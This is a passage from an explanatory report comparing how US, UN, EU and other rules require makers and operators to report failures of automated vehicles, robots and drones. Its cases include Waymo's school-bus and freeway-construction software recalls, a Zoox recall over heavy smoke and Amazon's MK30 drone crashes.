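NHTSA acknowledges that some states require additional reports, but it wants to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws with a single federal system. The Alliance wants to go further and prohibit separate state and local reporting for automated vehicles. If that happened and federal rules still required reports only of crashes, the US would lose the reports of bad driving that only states now require.

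### The UN's list of occurrences

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that Regulation No. 185 is binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. The technical regulation is for a group that includes the US, Canada and China, and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. Each government should start that process or explain in writing why it won't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, US companies continue to report under the Standing General Order.

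Reporting has an especially large role in the UN system. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the texts depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's own safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring of vehicles in use (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). If regulators approve a vehicle partly because its maker promises to monitor it, they need to hear about failures that didn't end in a crash.

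Sandhu and colleagues list the events a maker has to report as including:

- collisions
- emergency manoeuvres
- driving outside the conditions for which the maker designed the system
- cybersecurity incidents
- unauthorised modifications

A maker must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety-performance data every year. The UN requirements are broader than the US Order because they include emergency manoeuvres. A car that brakes hard and avoids a child may have performed one. NHTSA declined to ask for reports of successful interventions like this.

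The most urgent category, the "critical occurrence", is closer to a crash rule. In the draft that the US put out for comment, the thresholds for it and for a lesser "significant occurrence" included an injury needing medical attention and damage that left a vehicle needing a tow. Another possible trigger is delta-V, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance that would let makers of buses and lorries choose their own delta-V trigger, or none. Two bus makers could then report different numbers of critical occurrences after identical crashes.

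The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to these thresholds in February 2026. It said that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car with many sensors may need a tow after a trivial bump. It asked for the thresholds in NHTSA's Order instead. The bandage example is a fair criticism, and NHTSA's test of whether somebody went to hospital is clearer. The complaint about towing is harder to understand, because NHTSA's Order also requires a report when a vehicle is towed after a crash with an automated driving system. The Alliance later asked NHTSA to copy the UN's engagement window, so in both cases it preferred the rule that would lead to fewer reports.

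Britain raised its own concerns about the wording in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It considers the definition of "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent. Its other concerns include how thresholds for reportable occurrences interact with categories for systemic problems, and the lack of any requirement to record a remote termination, the command that disables a vehicle's automated driving from a distance. A company might send this command to every car at once after discovering a serious fault. Without a record of it, an investigator could struggle to distinguish the cars that failed from those the company stopped deliberately.

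The reporting rules are also unsettled for a taxi that stalls in a traffic lane. In the UN texts, a "mitigated risk condition" is the stopped state a car falls back to after a fault or a failed handover. Britain has raised questions about what makers should report and record after such a stop. Until governments agree, two countries applying the same regulation could treat an outage like the one in Wuhan differently.

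### Software changes and shared failures

The UN framework assumes that a vehicle will not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour in real time. Sandhu and colleagues call this a prohibition on self-modifying AI. This simplifies reporting, because a car's driving software should change only when its maker installs an update. The restriction as they describe it concerns learning inside the vehicle, so a maker could apparently still collect experience from the whole fleet, retrain the policy at its data centre and send out the result as a new version.

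Makers must have a process for managing software updates, but the drafting group left some questions about updates for later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's planned work includes "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring vehicles in use. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested handling AI by auditing a company's internal processes, including how it manages data, changes its models and monitors them in operation. One stated aim is to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would suit companies that release updates often, and it would make reports from the road more important because no authority would have examined each version beforehand.

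The reportable event that best fits a fleet-wide fault is "performance issues constituting an unreasonable risk to safety". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the term. It would cover deviations, degradations or limits in performance that affect a system's ability to drive in its intended conditions, when the events behind them pose an unreasonable risk or go beyond expected variation. Unlike a crash, such an issue can be in the software rather than in one car, so a maker could in principle report a bad version once, before it injured anybody.

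The same proposal would make the category less useful as an early warning. It would no longer list reduced safety margins, or hazard exposure above an overall threshold, as signs of a performance issue. These signs are the most likely to appear first when an update makes thousands of cars slightly worse. Without them, reporting would depend largely on the maker's own view of what counts as an unreasonable risk, and the maker has an incentive to judge its own software's risks reasonable.

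In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that deal with some of these gaps. The most relevant is an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. The Commission also wants to define the classes of occurrence by objective, measurable criteria, set delta-V thresholds for every type of vehicle covered, and specify how reported findings lead to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. These proposals are candidates for the drafting group's next phase of work, planned for 2026 to 2028, and none is yet law.

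A recovery plan would help in an outage like Wuhan's, but it would not settle whether a regulator receives 100 reports about stopped cars, one report about the outage, or both. The proposed path back to approval may matter more for faulty software, because it would give the authority a reason to ask whether many separate reports result from one flaw in the system it approved.

Finding that flaw may become harder. Japan told the drafting group in October that some makers' systems use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. It warned that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure in such a system or find its root cause, and proposed studying whether these systems need their own requirements. Any rule that treats failures as shared only once their cause is known would work badly for these systems.

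China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles that drive themselves in some or all of the conditions they are built for. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told a UN working party in January that the country's rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions.

### A car that passes a school bus

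In the US, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Suppose a driverless car drives past the bus without hitting anything. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars had made this mistake. The table shows what each rule would require for one such event, for 20 such events in a month across the fleet, and for one event in which the car also breaks the bus's mirror.

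| Rule | One pass, no contact | 20 passes, no contact | One pass and a broken mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | No report | No report | One monthly report, even if the damage is under $1,000 |
| California's noncompliance notices | One, if an officer sees it and issues a notice | Up to 20, depending on what officers see | One, if an officer issues a notice |
| UN rules | Only if it amounts to an unreasonable-risk performance issue | The same test, with a much stronger case for reporting | Reportable as a collision |

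The US result doesn't depend on how close the car came to a child. Even if the child broke an arm jumping out of the way, the incident would not be a crash under the Order, because no vehicle struck a person or property.

The result under the UN framework is less certain. The framework requires cars to comply with traffic law, so a car that does not respond to the bus's signals has failed to meet a requirement. But the car has not collided with anything, and if its software never recognised the signals, it won't have attempted an emergency manoeuvre either. A car that detected the bus late and braked hard could be easier to classify as reportable than one that never slowed down, because the maker of the second car would first have to discover the mistake and then decide that it posed an unreasonable risk.

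Twenty passes should make that decision easier, if someone at the company connects them. Under the US Order, repetition doesn't affect whether an incident must be reported. If a fleet drove past 20 school buses in a month and broke one mirror, the company would have to file only one report with NHTSA, for the broken mirror.

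## Which failures of other robots must be reported?

Road-vehicle rules don't cover robots that work indoors, in the air or, usually, on the pavement. Other laws apply there, and they may place the duty to report on an employer, a manufacturer or a pilot. Suppose an update makes a company's two-armed robots swing their arms ten centimetres wider. Some of the robots work in warehouses and others in private homes, and so far no arm has hit anyone. Where the robots work largely determines whether any authority learns of the change.

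| Setting | Who reports to whom | Reportable failure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace | Employer to the workplace regulator | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
| US home | Maker, importer or seller to the product-safety regulator | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours |
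| EU home | Maker to national authorities | A dangerous product, or an accident that kills or seriously harms someone | Without delay |
| US hospital | Maker to the FDA | A death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | Usually 30 days |
| EU hospital | Maker to national authorities | An incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |
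| US small drone | Pilot to the FAA | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or over $500 of damage to other property | 10 days |
| EU drone | Operator to the national aviation authority | An event that endangers people or aircraft, or could if nobody corrects it | 72 hours |

### Injuries at work

The US workplace rule has a high harm threshold. Employers do not have to report the wider swing, or an arm that knocks over a shelf, to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule. They do not even have to report a broken wrist if the hospital treats the worker without admitting them.

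The employer has the duty to report, but may not know that the robot was updated. If the wider swing severed one worker's finger at each of five companies, OSHA would receive five separate reports. None of the employers would have to mention the software or send a copy of the report to the robot's maker.

The published records are also brief. RecallCheck, a website that republishes US safety data, has one from May 2024 about a worker at an Amazon site in York, Pennsylvania, who lost part of a fingertip while lining up a conveyor with a loading dock. The narrative is one sentence, and the source of the injury is coded as "Conveyors unspecified". A robot injury described this way could be counted, but nobody could match it to a software version.

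### Robots in homes and on pavements

US law requires the companies that make and sell a home robot to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The wider swing could therefore be reportable on the day engineers discover it. But the company makes the first judgement about how dangerous the swing is, and it can investigate for up to ten working days before it has to decide.

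The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, imposes two duties on makers. A maker must warn the authorities and consumers if it has reason to believe its product is dangerous, and it must report any accident in which its product kills or seriously harms someone. Only the first duty could cover the swing. The Regulation lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors to consider in judging its safety, so a maker cannot disclaim responsibility for learned behaviour.

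Pavement delivery robots fit these categories badly. A robot that a company owns and operates is probably not a consumer product in US law, and OSHA's rule protects workers, not passers-by. If the robot isn't a motor vehicle either, the company may not have to report a pedestrian's broken leg to any federal agency, although a state or city may require a report as a condition of its permit. The same would apply to the 12 robots that went off the kerb. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a June 2026 UN status report in which expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need a vehicle category in future.

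### Surgical robots

Medical-device rules suit fleets better. For example, a surgical robot's arm might drift two millimetres after an update, and the surgeon might stop it before it touches anything. In the US, the maker must report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. In the EU, the maker must report it if the drift might have led to such harm. A harmless malfunction in one hospital can therefore be reportable because the same fault could cause harm in another.

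Somebody still has to notice a malfunction. An update that makes every robot slightly less precise, but keeps it within its specification, may produce no single event that a hospital would think of passing on. (Both systems also have arrangements for grouped reports.)

### Drones

The FAA's rule for small drones doesn't require pilots to report damage to the drone itself. If a software fault makes 20 drones crash in an empty field, their pilots don't have to report the crashes under that rule. Larger delivery services usually fly under other FAA rules and also have duties to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. An operator must notify the NTSB immediately if a drone kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval suffers substantial damage. The NTSB also requires notice of certain serious incidents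 even if they cause no damage, such as a flight-control malfunction.

European aviation law requires operators to report any event that could endanger an aircraft or a person if nobody corrects it, and then to analyse the event and follow up. An operator may therefore have to report that a drone miscalculated its height, even if it landed safely. If the drone needs neither a certificate nor a declaration, its operator must report an event only if someone is killed or seriously injured, or if a crewed aircraft is involved.

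### Two drones, four minutes apart

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation, describes two crashes of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone on 16 December 2024, during testing at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers while still 66 metres up. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 56 metres. The fall destroyed the first drone, but nobody was hurt in either crash.

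Both drones measured their height with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. False lidar readings caused them to register that they were already on the ground. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

The link to the update is well supported. The NTSB record, as republished in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. It is much less certain that rain triggered the defect. The probable cause does not mention rain, and FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

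The drone's design may also have mattered. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, detected one, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the newer drone was safer.

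Amazon continued customer deliveries in Texas and Arizona for another month. It paused them on 17 January 2025 for software changes, but said in a statement quoted in UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash* that the crashes were "not the primary reason". It later attributed the pause to desert dust interfering with the altitude sensors. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon tested its changes in more than 5,000 flights. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed about two and a half weeks later.

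The crashed drones were testing a software upgrade, so the drones serving customers may never have had the faulty version. But dust and the December fault affected the same safety-critical measurement. A regulator would want to know whether the two problems were related, and could not tell from a report on one wrecked drone.

The damage also made this fault so visible. RecallCheck's copy of the record classes the event as an accident with substantial damage. If the propellers had stopped half a metre above the pad, both drones might have survived the same software mistake, and Amazon might have had no accident to report. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in its public monitor, covers both crashes together and attributes them to rain. Its summary is AI-generated, and the claim that rain was the trigger is the most doubtful part of the story.

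### Other drone crashes, and few cases beyond them

Two drones can fail in the same way within minutes of each other for reasons other than a software update. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart, according to the NTSB's factual report, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at 6:58 that morning. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The report identifies no software change. The drones seem to have shared a gap in their information about the area, which is a different kind of fleet-level failure.

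An aircraft owners' association wrote to the FAA that the two collisions suggested "a systemic problem". It was commenting on Part 108, a proposed rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Delivery companies are expanding ahead of that rule, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

Damage affects how much attention later events receive. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and landed safely. Amazon reported it and the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB called it a "non-action event" and did not investigate. On 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable in a Detroit suburb. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that it hit a garage and became tangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating. An entry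 in The Machine Record, a private registry, adds that the drone lost a propeller (*An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*). No public evidence shows that an update caused either strike, but their similarity is a good reason to examine them together.

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an update to a humanoid, home or pavement robot led to injury or damage. This is only weak evidence that the updates are safe, because the public record is thin. OSHA's reports don't have to identify the software version, and US law restricts what the CPSC can publish from companies' hazard reports. A harmless change in behaviour may appear only in the company's own logs.

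### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a reporting duty for AI systems in general. Article 73 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, normally the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. As DLA Piper (2025) explain, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

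- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for robots. If a robot leaves a crate in a dark aisle and a worker trips over it an hour later, the provider can't avoid reporting just because the robot never touched the worker.

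The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete, so the provider need not wait until it has found the cause.

In autumn 2025 the European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template. Latham & Watkins expected a final version of the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the draft, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a malfunction may include misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. An update that makes a whole fleet worse would qualify as a malfunction, but it wouldn't be a serious incident until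 one of the four harms followed. This limits the duty's value for early detection of risks, which the Commission describes as one of the duty's purposes.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is reasonable for software with occasional releases, but a continually learning fleet changes by default. In the 96-robot system described earlier, a new version could replace the failed one in under half an hour. A provider of such a fleet would need to save the failed version automatically, and perhaps pause learning, before anyone had decided whether the incident was reportable.

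### When the duty starts

The start date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, 2 August 2026, is still formally correct but misleading on its own. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

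Article 73 has not been postponed, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have. This most likely means that the duty to report already exists but applies to almost nothing, and will take practical effect on the two later dates.

Older fleets may stay exempt after that. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the Omnibus, if a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same.

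For a learning robot, the exemption then depends on whether retraining changes the design. The AI Act treats a significant change as roughly equivalent to a "substantial modification", a term that excludes changes to a learning system that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. A company could therefore argue that its fleet remains exempt after years of planned learning, even if the robots end up behaving very differently. That argument would be harder to make for an unplanned change that affects safety.

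### Which robots Article 73 reaches

Article 73 covers fewer robots than its wording suggests. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes most warehouse, factory and humanoid robots, to a list of products that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own laws. Cars and aircraft, including drones, were already on that list. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to these products. Surgical robots remain under the Act, but under Article 73 their makers report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires reports of injuries.

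The reporting duty can still cover some robots under other product laws, such as toys, and robots with a high-risk use, such as a security robot that identifies people by their faces. A toy robot is covered only if its AI meets the high-risk conditions, which normally require the AI to be a safety component or the product itself.

The Omnibus narrows "safety component" to AI that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks, and excludes AI meant only for convenience, automation or better performance. A program that stops a robot's arm when a child comes near clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a learned policy for folding clothes does, even though it controls the arm that could hit the child. SRD Rechtsanwälte point out that AI can still qualify if its failure would endanger people. Without this second test, the rule would often not cover the policy most likely to change across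 a fleet.

### Machinery that changes after sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for learning machines. A maker must assess the hazards from a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess that part of the machine before sale.

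The Regulation also covers changes made after sale, including digital ones. A change counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A warehouse could take on these duties by retraining its robots to lift heavier boxes than the manufacturer planned. The manufacturer's own planned updates normally wouldn't count, although they could alter far more robots.

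A maker that learns its machine poses a risk must correct the machine and inform national authorities. This could cover the wider swing if the maker considers it risky. But these rules do not require makers to report incidents, whether single accidents or near misses. The control system must record the safety software installed after sale, but authorities see those records only if they ask.

This should change by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write the AI Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems, including those of Article 73, into the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that AI requirements for machinery will then appear only in that Regulation. If the Commission copies Article 73 closely, robot makers will have to report serious injuries, but not a fleet-wide change that has not yet hurt anyone. It could instead write a broader duty,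 since machinery authorities will be best placed to spot a hazardous update.

### Faulty and hijacked updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most robots that connect to a network, but not cars, medical devices or certified aircraft. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to tell national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency when an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product or a severe incident affects its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

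If an attacker places malicious code in a company's update channel, the company must report it even if no robot has installed the code, because the Act covers incidents "capable of" leading to malicious code in a product. One notification describes the whole problem, however many robots are at risk.

The Act usually doesn't cover honest mistakes. An update that makes robots misjudge kerbs is unsafe, but it doesn't weaken their protection against attackers. An update that accidentally removes the check on who may send commands is closer to a security incident. An update that stops every robot from starting could be argued either way, because the robots' functions are unavailable but nobody has breached their security.

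The maker's duty to report the two-armed warehouse robots could therefore depend on who changed them. If a hacker widened their swing, the maker would have 24 hours to warn the authorities, even if no arm had touched anyone. If the maker's own engineers widened it by accident, the robots might swing that way for months without a report, unless the maker decided they were dangerous.

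## When is the software itself reported as defective?

The federal crash rule does not require a report when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus without touching anything. Waymo still had to report this behaviour to NHTSA in December 2025 because it had decided to recall the software responsible, and Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations requires a report for such a recall. A Part 573 report describes a flaw that many vehicles share and includes individual events as evidence.

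### From a decision to a public record

The process starts with a decision inside the company, which at Waymo is made by its Safety Board. Recall law then gives the company five working days to report, so time spent investigating before the decision does not count toward the deadline.

A company reporting a defect fills in a standard form with the number of vehicles, the estimated percentage that have the defect, and a range of production dates. For a brake hose, those are the dates when a factory made it. Waymo and Amazon's driverless-taxi company, Zoox, enter the dates when they released software or changed how their fleets operate, so the range roughly identifies the faulty versions.

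The company then describes the defect and its dangers, lists the events and meetings that led to the decision, and explains the remedy. If it has no remedy yet, it files anyway and amends the report later. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter about one of Waymo's recalls, NHTSA told the company to send an amended report describing the remedy. It also required eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones.

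The form suits physical parts better than software. Waymo and Zoox mostly leave the spaces for a part number, size and supplier blank or mark them as not applicable. In six reports they filed between February 2024 and July 2026, the space for the cause is also blank or marked "not reported". Some of these reports explain the cause elsewhere, but the public may learn little about why the software failed.

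Even so, a defect report can group events that crash reports list separately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. The 16 collisions took place between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody. The report treats them as evidence of a single flaw in all software released before 7 November 2024, affecting 1,212 cars. However, Waymo defined the flaw loosely, attributing the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, which could cover several separate mistakes.

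### The school-bus release

Waymo was much more precise about the school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the fault to its release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had features to stop them blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, was still out.

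The older feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases. An engineer who tested that feature alone, or checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate, might have found nothing wrong.

The recall covers all releases from 20 August up to but not including the 5 November release. These ran on 3,067 cars, and Waymo estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions, so most of the cars had run the faulty software without a known violation.

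Waymo's repair and NHTSA's inquiry overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo first releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it across much of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early, in the first known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule |
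| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it has a fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 8 December | NHTSA receives the defect report |

The date of receipt comes from a recall-listing website's entry, *Safety Recall NHTSA · 25E084000* (2025). The version of the report NHTSA published is dated two days later.

The federal inquiry began with a single media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car stopped at a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. This also happened on 22 September, but the description differs enough from that of Waymo's first known event that there may have been two cars. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that there had probably been other similar events.

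That inference is sensible when so many cars run the same software. Waymo's engineers found the fault in another way that same month, while investigating a rise in how often cars passed school buses.

Waymo approved the hotfix 38 days after the first known event, and every affected car had it by day 56. The recall decision came on day 71. Repairing the cars first was right for safety, but the defect entered the public record late. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA was still asking about a software fix a week after the last car had received one.

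Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, doubted that the fix had worked. It told Waymo that it had recorded 19 illegal passings since the school year began. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the hotfix that day, so some or all of the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software. The latest citation that Waymo linked to the defect dates from 14 November, three days before it finished installing the hotfix. An investigator would need to know which version each car was running at the time to judge whether the hotfix had failed, and Waymo's defect report does not include this.

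Before deciding on a recall, the Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo said it believed the updated software did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Such comparisons help judge how dangerous the behaviour was, but they are less useful for deciding whether the August release was defective, because a release can outperform human drivers and still be worse than the one before it.

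### How many events does a defect need?

A single incident can be enough for a company to report its software as defective. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under a remote operator's guidance. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox identified no injuries and found no other event of this kind. It still reported that software in use since 23 April might not detect heavy smoke, and that all 105 cars concerned had the defect.

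Waymo's June 2026 freeway recall followed 13 known events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events but did not decide on a recall until 8 June, 58 days after the first event, compared with 17 days for Zoox.

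This doesn't show that Zoox is generally quicker to report a defect. Waymo decided on its flooded-road recall in only four days, also after a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026 and kept driving at reduced speed. The car should have stopped, so that one event was enough to show the mistake.

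Waymo attributed the freeway events to its software either failing to recognise construction zones or putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. NHTSA also learned early about the Zoox event at the fire, because the exemption programme that Zoox's cars operate under required the company to notify the agency.

| Recall | Known events | Vehicles | Dates covered | First event to recall decision |
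|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | 2 collisions | 444 | March 2022 to December 2023 | 58 days |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 16 collisions | 1,212 | March 2022 to November 2024 | 29 months |
| Waymo, school buses | 12 citations and at least one other event | 3,067 | August to November 2025 | 71 days |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 1 | 3,791 | March 2022 to April 2026 | 4 days |
| Waymo, freeway construction | 13 | 3,871 | March 2022 to May 2026 | 58 days |
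| Zoox, heavy smoke | 1 | 105 | April to July 2026 | 17 days |

The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet at the time, so it is a poor guide to how serious the defect was. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 cars to 3,871 in a little over two years as the company expanded.

The dates also need careful interpretation. Four of Waymo's five recalls start on 17 March 2022. Waymo is unlikely to have traced four different faults to that day, which probably marks the start of driverless operation for its fifth-generation system. Only the school-bus recall identifies a release that made the cars worse. In the other four, the software may have had the weakness all along, until particular conditions exposed it. Freeway driving had few chances to expose a weakness until recently, since Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026),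 in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and the second car hit the pickup several minutes later. Waymo's software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle towed this way, and the second car's software had not been corrected after the first collision. Waymo considered the situation exceptionally rare and both collisions minor, but it decided to file a defect report after repeated discussions with NHTSA.

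### When the failure comes back

Before the June recall, Waymo had already tried once to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. After the Phoenix events in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. The seven Bay Area events followed in May.

The June remedy was more ambitious. Waymo filed its defect report on 12 June, according to NHTSA (2026). A version NHTSA published, dated 17 June, described the promised software improvements in general terms, and the amended version of 2 July gave specifics. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo had also improved how it identified planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and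 by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

The failures returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane events, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

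The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted that they had continued after the corrective actions that followed the May events. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips across the US.

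On 19 November Waymo filed two more defect reports. One recall, for closed freeway lanes, covers 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in the 11 related events. The other recall is for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished installing the fix for the intersection fault on 6 November but was still working on a lasting remedy for the closed lanes.

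### The old defect or a new one?

The autumn freeway events are clearly a recurrence, meaning a failure of the same kind after a remedy for it has been installed. It is less clear whether the same defect caused them. Waymo's June software could have left part of the old defect in place, or a later release could have introduced a new one, as the August 2025 release did with school buses.

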